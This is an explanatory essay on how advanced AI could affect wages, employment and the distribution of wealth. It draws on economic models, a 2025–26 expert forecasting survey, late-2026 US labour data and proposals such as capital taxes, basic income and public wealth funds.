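A zone without AI would need land and tools as well as workers. *Wages under superintelligence*, a blog post, argues that if AI can produce more than people with every machine, AI companies will outbid people for the machines, and people will earn only what they can make with their bare hands. One reader replied that the Amish live much better than that. This is a fair answer for a community that owns its farms and can keep them, but not for people who would have to rent land at the price AI companies would pay.

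Finally, Thompson and colleagues question whether computing will become abundant soon. They cite a finding that, for tasks computer vision can already do, people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. But their evidence about AI's abilities is out of date. In October 2025 they suggested that matching people might take vastly more computing, citing a best AI score of 16% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2. Scores have since risen far above that.

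### Why full automation could move wages either way

Philip Trammell (2025) shows in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* that the effect depends on how well people and machines work together, and on whether everything else can grow with them. The next table uses three of Trammell's formulas, with labour (L) fixed at 1 unit and machinery (K) growing from 1 to 100.

| Production | Output | Wage | Labour share |
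|---|---|---|---|
| (√K + √L)² | 4 → 121 | 2 → 11 | 50% → 9% |
| K + L | 2 → 101 | 1 → 1 | 50% → 1% |
| √(K + L) | 1.4 → 10 | 0.35 → 0.05 | 25% → 0.5% |

With the first formula, machines can produce everything alone, but people still make them somewhat more productive, and wages rise more than fivefold. With K + L, people and machines are interchangeable, and wages don't change. With the last formula, they are also interchangeable but have to share something fixed, such as land, and wages fall by 86%.

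Wages can also fall without any crowding if investors stop buying tools for people because machines that work alone are more profitable. For example, an employer that spends everything on data centres may leave its office workers with old laptops.

Trammell also criticises the low wage that Korinek and Suh predict under full automation. They vary how easily machines can replace people while holding another parameter in their formula fixed. Holding a different parameter fixed would be just as reasonable and could give almost any wage. The fall to exactly 1.0 in the earlier table therefore partly results from how they set up the model.

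Some economists are more hopeful. Caselli and Manning (2019), in *Robot arithmetic*, find that new technology will raise average wages if machines and other investment goods become cheaper relative to consumer goods, as they have been. In Yango (2026), *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, AI lowers wages only if it replaces labour much more easily than standard estimates suggest. But those estimates are based on machines that could do only some of people's work, so they are weak evidence about machines that can do all of it.

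Natural resources may eventually determine what happens to wages. Trammell thinks crowding is a weak force for now, because only a small part of income goes to the owners of natural resources. Matthew Barnett, in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), expects it to outweigh technological progress eventually. New technology could keep wages up for many years, but it can't improve for ever. Productivity growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output by about 10¹²⁹, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slowed, a growing population of AI workers would bid up the price of land and energy until human wages could no longer buy enough food. Barnett guesses the chance of this is one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100.

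The physical limit is a strong argument about the very long run, but we can infer little from it about the next 20 years. In Korinek and Suh's model, if a fixed resource receives 10% of income, wages peak after about 10 years even if automation continues at its traditional pace. If AI also automates research, wages can instead rise without limit. Korinek and Suh did not combine the fixed resource and automated research in one model, so they leave open which effect would be larger.

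### Unemployment, low wages and a low labour share

These models predict very little unemployment, because wages fall until employers are willing to hire everyone who wants to work at the going wage. In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), workers whom AI can replace move to other tasks and earn less, while pay for the people who build AI and work alongside it grows faster than the economy.

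For the same reason, comparative advantage doesn't guarantee people a living wage. According to this principle, people benefit from specialising in whatever they are relatively best at, even if AI is better at everything. Barnett accepts that this would leave people with something to do, but points out that the work might not pay enough to live on.

Low demand for labour can show up as unemployment or as low pay, depending partly on the law. Suppose AI can do a clerk's job for $2 an hour. With a minimum wage of $10, the clerk loses the job. Without one, the clerk can keep it for $2 an hour, or stop looking for work and no longer be counted as unemployed.

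A low labour share doesn't imply that workers are poor, because the average hourly wage is the labour share multiplied by output per hour. If the labour share falls from 60% to 50% while output rises from $100 to $150 an hour, the average wage rises from $60 to $75.

Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, argue that automation has already raised wages. They prove that, with competition and constant returns, the labour share that maximises wages depends only on the amount of capital per worker. They estimate that the labour share is above this level in the United States and 11 other rich countries, so more automation should raise average wages there. They attribute about 16% of American wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the falling labour share.

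The general point is sound, and both tables contain examples of it. The estimates are less reliable because they depend on the logarithm of capital per hour of work, and therefore on the unit of measurement. In the simplest version of the formula, measuring American capital in thousands of dollars instead of dollars would reverse the result. Autor and Kausik warn that the labour share can also fall because powerful firms keep more of the income, which lowers wages directly. An average can hide large losses in some occupations.

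When wages make up a small part of national income, how well people live depends on who owns the capital and how governments tax it. Someone who earns $2 an hour could still be rich if they also had a large income from shares.

### Which measurements would tell the models apart

The labour share is a poor test because it falls in all three rows of Trammell's table. Tracking people's pay after AI takes over part of their job would be more useful. If their hourly pay rises, the tasks they still do are probably scarce, as in the early stages of Korinek and Suh's model. If pay falls in one occupation after another while output grows quickly, automation is probably advancing faster than capital is accumulating.

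Where Zhu's ceiling determines pay, wages should follow the price of computing, not the number of available workers. For example, a chip shortage would raise translators' pay, but having fewer translators would not.

Researchers can also measure replacement costs directly. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, describes a method that fixes a target result and finds the lowest cost at which an AI agent can reach it. In a related test, METR compared AI agents with people at speeding up a program that programmers had already optimised heavily. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that people needed about 16 hours for each 1% improvement, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. Six AI models were cheaper than people only up to a spending level that ranged from $0 to $3,300 across models. METR considers the human figure very uncertain, and newer models have appeared since.

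Costs like these matter as much as the better-known measurements of how long a task AI can complete. The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that those measurements leave out what the work costs. An AI that can do a week of an engineer's work does little to lower the engineer's pay if it costs ten times as much as the engineer.

To test Barnett's forecast, economists could track how much of national income goes to the owners of land, energy and minerals. If that share stayed small while AI did more of the work, crowding would not yet be a good reason to expect wages to fall. If the share rose rapidly, that would be an early warning of falling wages, even if wages were still going up.

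## What job data and expert forecasts show

Economic models predict different wages under full automation, and they can't show which of their assumptions are right. But economists can say what they expect, and data on hiring and unemployment show how less capable AI has affected jobs so far.

### What economists expect if AI becomes very capable

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked people to forecast the American economy in 2030 and 2050, first with everything considered and then supposing that AI had reached a certain level by the end of 2030. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they collected answers from 69 economists, 52 AI experts at companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours on average. Respondents considered three scenarios:

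- In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. It can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, but it rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems.
- In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all freelance software jobs of up to five days. Robots can load a dishwasher in any American home as fast as most people, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can.
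- In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. It can compress years of research into months or days and manage a company as well as a highly competent chief executive.

A capability counts only if AI is as reliable as a human professional and costs no more. The scenarios describe what AI can do, and regulation or habit could still stop people from using it. The rapid scenario comes close to advanced AI, but people still set the overall direction in it.

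On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. The table shows median forecasts for 2050. Participation is the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one.

| | Recent figure | Economists, everything considered | Economists, rapid scenario | AI experts, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly economic growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 5.3% |
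| Participation | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55% | 54% |
| Unemployment | 4.0% | 5% | 6% | 8% |
| Labour share | 55.5% | 50% | 45% | 40% |
| Median household income | $80,610 | $93,175 | $100,000 | $95,000 |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth | 71.2% | 75% | 80% | 80% |

The economists' median forecasts imply that wages would be higher in the rapid scenario. The economy of 2050 would be about 25% larger than in their overall forecast. Workers would get 45% of it instead of 50%, so total pay would be about 13% higher. Fewer people would be working, so average pay per worker would be about 20% higher. This estimate is rough because it combines medians from separate questions. But it suggests that the typical economist expects something like the early, high-wage stage of Korinek and Suh's model, even with AI that surpasses people at most tasks.

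Economists expected the typical household to gain much less than the economy as a whole, with its income only 7% higher in the rapid scenario than in the overall forecast. They also expected Americans to rate their lives at 6.5 on a ten-point scale in the rapid scenario, against 6.7 in the slow one. That difference is too small to mean much, but they evidently did not expect rapid progress to make people happier.

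Karger and colleagues estimate that AI would account for a little over half of the fall in labor force participation. Economists' median forecast for the participation rate in 2050 is about 59% in the slow scenario and 55% in the rapid one, a difference of roughly 10 million people.

This estimate depends on who answered. Only about 3% of invited experts completed the survey, and European and early-career economists were more likely to respond. Karger and colleagues therefore gave more weight to other economists' answers. Without that adjustment, the economists' median forecasts would be 58% for participation in the rapid scenario and 4% for growth.

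#### How uncertain the economists were

There is a great deal of uncertainty around the medians. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, reports that in the rapid scenario the economists saw an 80% chance that growth in 2050 would be between 1% and 7%, and an 80% chance that labour force participation would be between 45.5% and 61%. At today's population, a fall in participation to 45% would take more than 45 million people out of the labour force. When Karger and colleagues pooled all the economists' forecasts, they found about a 14% chance that participation would be below that level.

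Even the median forecasts for the rapid scenario have precedents. American growth averaged about 4% a year from 1951 to 1973, labor force participation was below 60% in the 1960s, and the richest tenth last held 80% of wealth in 1939. These comparisons are less reassuring than they sound. Participation was low in the 1960s largely because many married women did not do paid work, and most of them shared a husband's wage. A household where AI has replaced the only earner would not have that wage.

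Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents' forecasts may have stayed too close to the past because the survey displayed historical data prominently. Economists also relied on history in their written explanations, especially on how long electricity and computers took to raise productivity, but very capable AI might shorten that delay.

#### Catastrophe remains in these forecasts

The rapid scenario allows for catastrophe. Karger and colleagues told respondents to enter growth of −100% if they thought human economic activity would cease, and some economists listed existential risk among the extreme possibilities.

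Excluding catastrophe would probably change the medians very little but could raise the lower ends of the ranges a lot. If someone gives catastrophe an 8% chance, their median forecast is at about the 46th percentile of the outcomes without catastrophe, so it would barely move. The bottom of their 80% range is at about the 2nd percentile of those outcomes, so it would rise considerably. Nobody can make this correction properly, because respondents did not give the probability of catastrophe separately.

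### What the experts disagree about

People who argue about AI and the economy may disagree about how capable AI will become, or about what capable AI would do. To separate the two, Karger and colleagues split the variance of the forecasts, a standard measure of how widely they are spread:

total variance = average variance within scenarios + variance between scenario averages

They then divided each part into the uncertainty of individual forecasters and the disagreement between forecasters. For this calculation they treated the slow and moderate scenarios as one. These are the shares for economists' forecasts of 2050:

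| Source of variance | Growth | Participation |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about effects within a scenario | 75.3% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about effects within a scenario | 19.4% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Two economists who both assume rapid AI progress can still forecast very different rates of labor force participation, such as 50% and 60%. Disagreement of this kind contributes about 200 times as much to the overall uncertainty in the participation forecasts as disagreement over whether rapid progress will happen. Most economists were also very unsure of their own forecasts, and this contributes the most.

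The 2050 result is less reliable because the scenarios fix AI's abilities only for 2030. Two people who both assume slow progress until then may still disagree about whether machines will do all work by 2045 or remain assistants. The calculation counts this disagreement about AI as disagreement about economics. The problem is much smaller for the 2030 forecasts, where disagreement about effects still accounts for 11.6% of the variance in participation, compared with 0.2% for disagreement about the scenario. So the main finding seems right, at least for the next few years.

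Karger and colleagues also note that each scenario combines mental and physical skills, so two people who assume "rapid progress" may picture different machines. Judging by the written answers, they think this mattered little, because most people who departed from the descriptions made the same change, expecting faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics.

### Which scenario looked closest in late 2026

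Respondents answered before most of the advances of 2026. By the end of that year, the moderate scenario looked closest to reality, although it was meant to describe 2030.

The slow scenario, in which AI rarely solves difficult problems in new ways, had already become hard to believe for mental work. Mowshowitz reported that Claude had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI wrote nearly all the code at many companies.

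The rapid scenario had not happened either, except perhaps in mathematics. It requires AI that no freelance programmer, paralegal or bookkeeper can outperform, and robots that can work in any home in the world. Robotics still looked closer to the slow scenario. In tests by Kapoor and colleagues, AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research.

Ruling out the slow scenario would not change the economists' forecasts much. Their median growth forecasts for the years to 2030 were 2.0% in the slow scenario, 2.6% in the moderate one and 3.3% in the rapid one. The average, weighted by the scenarios' probabilities, is about 2.5%. Dropping the slow scenario and rescaling the other two probabilities raises it only to about 2.8%. A separate panel that answered in February 2026 gave rapid progress a higher probability and still made similar economic forecasts.

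### Which policies the respondents favoured

Karger and colleagues also asked what six policies would do by 2030. Economists thought retraining displaced workers, with up to $25,000 a year for two years, would raise participation by about 1 percentage point in the rapid scenario. That would offset nearly half of the 2.2-point gap between their slow and rapid forecasts for 2030. Some doubted that people could retrain as fast as AI improved.

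The economists expected a federal job guarantee to raise labour force participation by 1 to 2 percentage points, the most of any policy, but only 13.7% of them supported it, compared with 57.1% of the public. They expected a basic income of $1,000 a month, funded by a 15% sales tax, to lower participation by 2 points and leave growth unchanged; 37.4% of economists and 47.9% of the public supported it. Retraining was the most popular policy among economists, at 71.8%, but they gave it only a 10% chance of becoming law by the end of 2026.

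A policy's effect on labor force participation is a poor measure of its value if machines can do most work. Someone who uses a basic income to leave a job they hate lowers participation but may be better off.

### American jobs in late 2026

American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier. Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, although analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) quotes one economist who called the jobs report "awesomely strong", while *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026) quotes another who called it "a shocker".

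They could disagree so sharply because unemployment fell as people left the labour force. Official statistics count people as unemployed only if they are looking for work. Over the year, unemployment fell by about 0.9 million people and the labour force shrank by about 1 million, so the fall in unemployment did not come from more people having jobs. A separate survey of employers, though, showed about 800,000 more jobs in the year to October, after revisions. Participation had fallen to 61.8%, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), not far above the 61% that economists in Karger and colleagues' survey expected for early 2030.

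AI is not necessarily the reason. One bank economist told Carbonaro that an ageing workforce and lower immigration mean the country needs fewer new jobs to keep unemployment low. Hourly pay rose 3.0% over the year while prices rose about 3.7%, so the average worker's pay bought slightly less. But many things besides AI affect both figures.

#### Slower hiring

Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, looked at how people move in and out of unemployment. If the share of workers who lose or leave their jobs each month is s, and the share of unemployed people who find one is f, the unemployment rate settles near

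u = s / (s + f)

If s is 1% and f is 24%, unemployment is 4%. If f drops to 19%, unemployment rises to 5%, even though people are losing jobs at the same rate as before.

Kaymak found that since late 2022, unemployment has risen more in occupations whose tasks AI can do than in other occupations, especially among young people. Workers in these occupations have been taking longer to find new jobs, though they have not been losing jobs faster.

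AI probably explains only part of the slowdown in hiring. *Aggregate or Structural?* (Borovičková and Macaluso, 2026) breaks down the fall in the national job-finding rate since mid-2023 by type of worker. The rate fell most for people with stable work histories in occupations highly exposed to AI, but less-exposed workers accounted for about half of the total fall.

Slower hiring can still add up to many missing jobs. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes research that extended the 2005–2019 trend in white-collar employment and found 1.5 million fewer jobs by late 2026 than the trend implied. The researchers caution that high interest rates and overhiring during the pandemic may explain some of the gap.

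#### Recent graduates

If employers respond to AI by hiring less, people looking for a first job should notice early. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used a national household survey to study graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026. They compared the change in this group's unemployment since previous summers with the change among older graduates and among young people without degrees. They also calculated a broader unemployment rate that included graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one, which was nearly two percentage points higher. They found no statistically significant increase by either measure.

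This method detects AI's effect only if it hurts recent graduates more than the comparison groups. If unemployment rose by one point among both recent and older graduates, the gap between them would not change. Still, the raw figures didn't jump in 2026 either, so a large effect on graduate unemployment looks unlikely.

The main contrary evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which used monthly records from the largest American payroll company. It found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed work, after allowing for changes that affected whole firms. Employment of experienced workers in the same occupations was stable.

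Both findings could be true, because a graduate who can't get work as a programmer and takes a job in a café is not unemployed. Researchers also disagree about the cause. Associated Press' *Young and unemployed?* (2026) describes a study in which the Federal Reserve Bank of New York blamed remote work, on the grounds that it makes firms more reluctant to hire inexperienced people. Fairlie and Wu found some support for this, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues still got similar results when they left out jobs that people can do remotely.

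### Goldman's estimate of one worker in eleven

The bank Goldman Sachs expects larger job losses later. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, reports that the bank's economist Joseph Briggs estimates AI could displace up to 9% of workers, or about 15 million Americans, over a decade. Briggs assumed that AI would eventually raise productivity by 15% and used decades of data on earlier technologies to estimate how many workers such a gain would displace. In 2025, he and a colleague made the same assumption and estimated 6% to 7%, within a range of 3% to 14%.

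Displaced workers usually find other jobs, so displacing 9% of workers does not mean 9% will be unemployed at once. If 15 million people lost their jobs evenly over ten years and each needed six months to find another, they would add about 0.4 percentage points to the unemployment rate at any time. If they all lost their jobs within two years, they would add about 2.2 points, and more if finding work took longer.

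Briggs thinks the job losses will be concentrated in recessions. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, was stable while the economy grew, but fell in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020 and did not recover. Across 25 occupations that past technology disrupted, employment fell by an extra 4% over five years for each percentage point that national unemployment rose. Concentrated losses would be more painful, but governments might also respond faster, judging by the pandemic.

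Even if Briggs is right, a 15% productivity gain is far short of full automation. AI would help with much of the economy's work, but people would still do most of it.

### Amodei's forecast and his economist's reading

In May 2025 Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. For unemployment to rise from its November 2026 level to even 10%, more than 10 million additional people would have to be unemployed. Professional forecasters don't expect such a rise soon. The three forecasts Carbonaro cites put American unemployment in 2027 between 4.1% and 4.5%.

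Peter McCrory, head of economics at Amodei's company, Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that AI had not significantly affected the American labour market. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, sets out McCrory's reasons. Unemployment had risen no faster among workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude than among other workers. There was no occupation in which Claude handled every task, and complex work still needed people to direct the AI and catch its mistakes. McCrory did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within the next year.

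McCrory's comparison seems to conflict with Kaymak's, but McCrory measured exposure to AI by what people use Claude to automate, while Kaymak measured it by what AI can do. An employer might stop hiring for a job because AI seems likely to do it soon, even if few people use Claude for it yet.

The headline's conclusion about Amodei is also premature, because the five-year period in his forecast runs until May 2030. The early part of the forecast failed, since unemployment was far below 10% after one year and after eighteen months. Amodei has changed his emphasis more than once. In May 2026 he suggested that if AI did 90% of a job, people might become ten times as productive by focusing on the remaining 10%. In June he argued that lasting job losses might be intrinsic to the technology.

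His example in May works only while 10% of the job remains for people. McCrory's reasons also depend on people still having tasks, so little about full automation follows from either argument.

### What the absence of mass unemployment shows

The lack of a layoff wave so far is good evidence that AI can become very capable at some tasks without quickly causing mass unemployment. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that average weekly claims for unemployment benefits were at their lowest level on record in November. Anyone who expected the AI of 2026 to cause a wave of layoffs should now be less confident about their other forecasts.

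The calm job market of 2026 is much weaker evidence about full automation, because optimists and many pessimists would have expected it. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, for example, wages grow at first even when they later collapse. Suppose someone considers the two views equally likely, and thinks a calm 2026 had a 95% chance if the optimistic view is right and an 80% chance if the pessimistic view is right. The calm should raise their confidence in the optimistic view only from 50% to about 54%. These numbers are invented, but similar ones would also produce a small change.

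Unemployment might stay low even if the pessimists are right, because workers may accept very low pay or stop looking for work. Pay and labor force participation are therefore at least as important to watch as unemployment, as is how long experienced workers in occupations exposed to AI take to find new jobs.

The next recession would be a better test than another year of growth. If Briggs is right, employers will replace many workers with AI during the recession, and those jobs will not come back when the economy recovers.

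## Who would receive the new wealth

Suppose advanced AI raises a country's yearly output from 100 to 400, and workers used to receive 60% of output. If their share falls to 20%, total wages still rise, from 60 to 80. If it falls to 5%, total wages fall to 20. The owners of capital then receive 380, and a tax of about 10.5% on that income would raise the 40 that workers lost. The country could easily afford this, even on top of its existing taxes, but it would need the political will and a way to tax owners who can move their money abroad.

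The tax rate needed depends heavily on the goal. Replacing the lost 40 only restores workers' original income, while owners' income after tax still rises from 40 to 340. Giving workers 60% of the larger economy would require a 58% tax. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* finds a similar contrast in a model where the tax falls on workers who build AI. As AI improves, the rate that keeps replaced workers at their old level of consumption rises and then falls, while the rate that shares the gains equally keeps rising.

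Compensation would be harder to pay for if AI replaced many workers before it created much wealth. Suppose output rises only from 100 to 105 while the labour share drops from 60% to 45%. Total wages fall by about 13, and making up that loss would take more than 70% of owners' gains. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Philip Trammell called this possible but unlikely, because AI that could replace so many people would probably also make the economy grow fast. The exception would be AI that cost only slightly less than the workers it replaced.

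In the same interview, Alex Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, cited American telephone operators as an example of job losses too gradual to cause an emergency. Machines replaced them from about 1920 to 1940, and most found other work at lower pay.

### The American labour share in 2026

American employees received 49.6% of gross domestic income in wages and benefits in the third quarter of 2026. According to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), 2026 is on track to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which they receive less than half. One percentage point of a $33 trillion economy is about $330 billion a year, or nearly $1,000 per American.

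Another official measure covers businesses outside farming and includes an estimate of self-employed people's earnings from their own work. It was 63.9% in early 2000, as Crosby (2026) notes in *A new low for American workers*. By the second quarter of 2026 it had fallen to 52.8%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*.

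AI is only one possible cause of the fall in labour's share of US income. In EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve dates the start of the decline to 2001, more than two decades before ChatGPT. Sunil (2026), in *US workers' share of GDP falls to record low*, points to globalisation and weaker unions as well as automation. The AI boom could also lower the labour share without replacing any workers, if chip makers and other suppliers earn huge profits while employing few people. Imas mentions a paper that finds no long-run fall when the accounting rules are kept the same.

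### Why full automation could make inequality extreme

In December 2025, Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century* revived an argument by the French economist Thomas Piketty. He claimed that without heavy redistribution, wealth tends to become ever more concentrated, because rich people save more of their income and earn higher returns on their savings.

Trammell and Patel think this was wrong about the past. A worker gets little use from a third hammer, so as owners accumulated hammers, each hammer earned less, and workers, now relatively scarce, earned more. The essay compares owners of capital to people who own the only oases in a desert. One owner who digs another oasis gets richer, but if they all keep digging until the desert is a swamp, water becomes so cheap that together they earn less than before. This helps explain why capital's share of income in rich countries has historically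 stayed between 20% and 40%, even though the amount of capital grew enormously.

Full automation would end this correction because robots would no longer need workers to be useful. As owners kept adding robots, their share of income would approach 100%.

Income would then depend almost entirely on who owned the capital. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income and 0.75 for wealth. The highest income figure on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

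Shares in public companies are even more concentrated. The richest 1% of Americans own 54% of the shares that households hold, and the poorer half own 1%. If people received the 380 of capital income from the earlier example in these proportions, the richest 1% would get about 205 and the poorer half 3.8. This exaggerates the gap somewhat, because people hold other kinds of wealth too. But housing makes up about half of the poorer half's assets, and a cheap house in Kansas City wouldn't contribute to a robot factory's output.

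Trammell and Patel expect the gap to keep widening after that. Suppose two families start with equal fortunes, and the first fortune grows by 8% a year while the second grows by 5% because its owners spend more. After 50 years the first family is four times as rich as the second, and after a century it is 17 times as rich. Today, people without inherited money can overtake old fortunes by founding companies. They would lose that chance once AI systems founded the companies, since the profits would go to whoever owned the AI.

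Rich investors can also buy into private companies that small savers can't. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. Trammell sounded less worried about this in the 2026 interview, because most large companies are still public and OpenAI and Anthropic seemed likely to go public too.

Inheritance would also matter more. Today, most young people build savings from wages. Without wages, their wealth would depend on what their parents passed on, and a family that spent its fortune could not earn it back.

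Trammell and Patel therefore want a high, progressive tax on capital, and heavier taxes on large inheritances. They think inheritance taxes would reduce saving by less than other capital taxes would, partly because about half of what people leave is money they would have spent if they had lived longer. Taxing land and minerals would do even less harm, since nobody can move them abroad or produce less of them. But natural resources earn only about 5% of world income. If the same were true in the example, a government that took all the income from natural resources would raise 20, half of what workers lost.

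The tax would have to be global because capital moves so easily. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, and one of them raises its taxes. If capital earns 5% a year and the investor sends all new investment to the other country, it takes around a decade for the investor to have twice as much there as in the first. If capital earns 100%, it takes less than a year. But according to the essay, a global agreement would be hard to enforce, because a tax haven that attracted most of the world's robots might outgrow the countries trying to punish it.

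### Albrecht's objections

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that capital's share of income could rise a great deal but doubts that it would approach 100%. Unless machines can perfectly replace people in everything, that would require owners to keep adding capital indefinitely, and they will add it only while it is profitable. Rapid progress makes new machines less profitable because they become obsolete sooner. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year and savers want a 3% return, a new machine has to earn 33% of its price a year. Owners stop adding machines once returns fall below that, which might happen when capital receives 70% or 80% of income.

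In the example, total wages are 80 if the labour share is 20%, but only 20 if it is 5%. So Albrecht's objection matters a lot to workers, even though owners get most of the income in both cases. The 33% hurdle looks high by today's standards, but a robot factory that could build a copy of itself within a year would easily clear it, at least until land or energy ran short.

People might also keep the labour share up by paying for things they prefer humans to provide, such as live music. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell expects this to slow the fall in the labour share but not reverse it, because AI would keep inventing new products that compete for people's money and time. Similarly, original Coca-Cola fell from over 50% of American soda sales in 1940 to less than 20% today because other companies invented new drinks. But soda sales are weak evidence about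 whether patients would accept a robot nurse. Trammell adds that most worries about inequality would remain if the labour share settled below 5%.

Albrecht's other objection is that a capital tax would hurt workers. Suppose savers insist on earning 4% after tax. If the government takes half of all returns, they will invest only in projects that yield at least 8%. People then build less equipment, workers produce less, and wages fall. A global agreement would stop owners from moving their money abroad, but they could still spend it instead of saving it. In the standard model, if saving responds fully, workers eventually lose more in wages than the tax raises, so even giving them all the revenue wouldn't make up for the loss.

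Trammell and Patel concede that their tax would slow growth more than capital taxes do today, but they still consider it worthwhile. A good reply to the claim about wages is that a smaller stock of capital hurts workers only if more capital would have raised their pay. If people and machines were interchangeable, more capital would not raise pay, and the tax would reduce growth but not wages. If the tax lowered growth from 20% to 18% a year, output after 20 years would be 29% smaller than without the tax, but still 27 times as large as at the start.

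A heavy capital tax would therefore do the most harm during the transition, while most people still live on wages. A flat tax on consumption, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone, might work better in those years. Trammell and Patel added this option in January 2026. The tax doesn't discourage saving, because people pay the same rate whether they spend now or later. It would give everyone an income, but it wouldn't stop wealth from becoming more concentrated.

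People disagree about whether that concentration would be bad in itself. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) says he would happily accept a long and very rich life in a world where other people own galaxies. He thinks a very small tax could keep everyone in luxury if a government could enforce it. He worries more that great wealth turns into power. He also objects that Trammell and Patel assume that humans will own the capital and that property rights will last. Human control over AI makes human ownership more likely, but a government run by people can still confiscate property.

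### Ways to share the wealth

Trammell recommends separating how a government raises money from how it hands the money out. A basic income and a public fund that buys shares both need a source of money, such as a tax.

| Instrument | Who pays | Who controls it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital tax | Owners, and workers if investment falls | Legislators | Owners move their money or save less |
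| Consumption tax | Everyone, in proportion to spending | Legislators | Wealth keeps concentrating |
| Public wealth fund | Taxpayers at first, then the fund's own returns | Politicians and fund managers | Governments raid it or invest badly |
| Basic income | Whoever pays the tax behind it | The government of the day | A later government cuts it |
| Personal shares in AI firms | Taxpayers, or existing shareholders | Each owner | The firms fail, or people sell too early |

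Imas shares the worry that a basic income depends on whoever is in power, and sees personal shares as safer because they are property. But it is hard to know which shares to hand out, because Anthropic might fail while an unknown robotics company took over its business. Buying a small piece of every publicly traded company would avoid most of this risk, though it would leave out firms that stay private. Shares also take years to pay much, whereas a government can top up low incomes as soon as a law passes. Imas therefore expects countries to combine several policies.

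Alaska shows that a public fund can pay residents a yearly dividend, but also that the government can cut it. Since 1976 the state has invested part of its oil income in a fund that is now worth more than $80 billion, or over $100,000 per resident. The dividends began in 1982. The state constitution protects the money in the fund, but not the dividend. When oil revenue collapsed, the governor cut the 2016 payment by about half, to $1,022, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. In 2025 the dividend was $1,000, and well over half of what the state took from the fund that year went to other government spending.

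A fund that could replace wages would have to be far larger. Even Norway's oil fund provides only about $9,000 per person a year if the government spends 3% of it. An American fund of the same size per person would have to hold roughly $100 trillion, about three times the country's yearly output. Buying shares before AI raised their price would be much cheaper. If the price later rose tenfold, $10 trillion of early purchases would be enough.

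The United States has begun to give children shares on a very small scale. Under a 2025 law, the government puts $1,000 into an investment account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. The accounts opened for contributions in July 2026, and the money goes into funds that track the American stock market. At 7% a year after inflation, the $1,000 would grow to about $3,400 by the child's eighteenth birthday. The government could use the same accounts to hand out much larger sums.

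In 2026 OpenAI suggested relying more on taxes on capital, such as higher taxes on large capital gains, corporate income or lasting profits from AI. According to *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, a tax on AI profits would not at first cover the losses of the workers AI replaces, even if a single company had a monopoly. In its model, the monopoly's profits initially grow more slowly than those losses, and a tax could cover them only later.

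### Countries that live by selling labour

All these instruments depend on the winners and losers living under the same government. For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. Trammell and Patel attribute this to the large number of workers in poor countries who became much more productive once they had modern equipment. Bangladesh earns more than four fifths of its export income from clothing. In Nepal, the money that workers send home from abroad equals about a quarter of the economy. Full automation would let foreign customers do without most of this labour.

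The world's average income could then rise even if most people lost income. Suppose, in round numbers, that one billion people in rich countries produce $60 trillion a year and the other seven billion people produce $50 trillion. AI quadruples output in the rich countries, but the other countries lose export markets and their output falls by a fifth. World output rises by about 155%, from $110 trillion to $280 trillion, while the average income of the seven billion people outside the rich countries falls.

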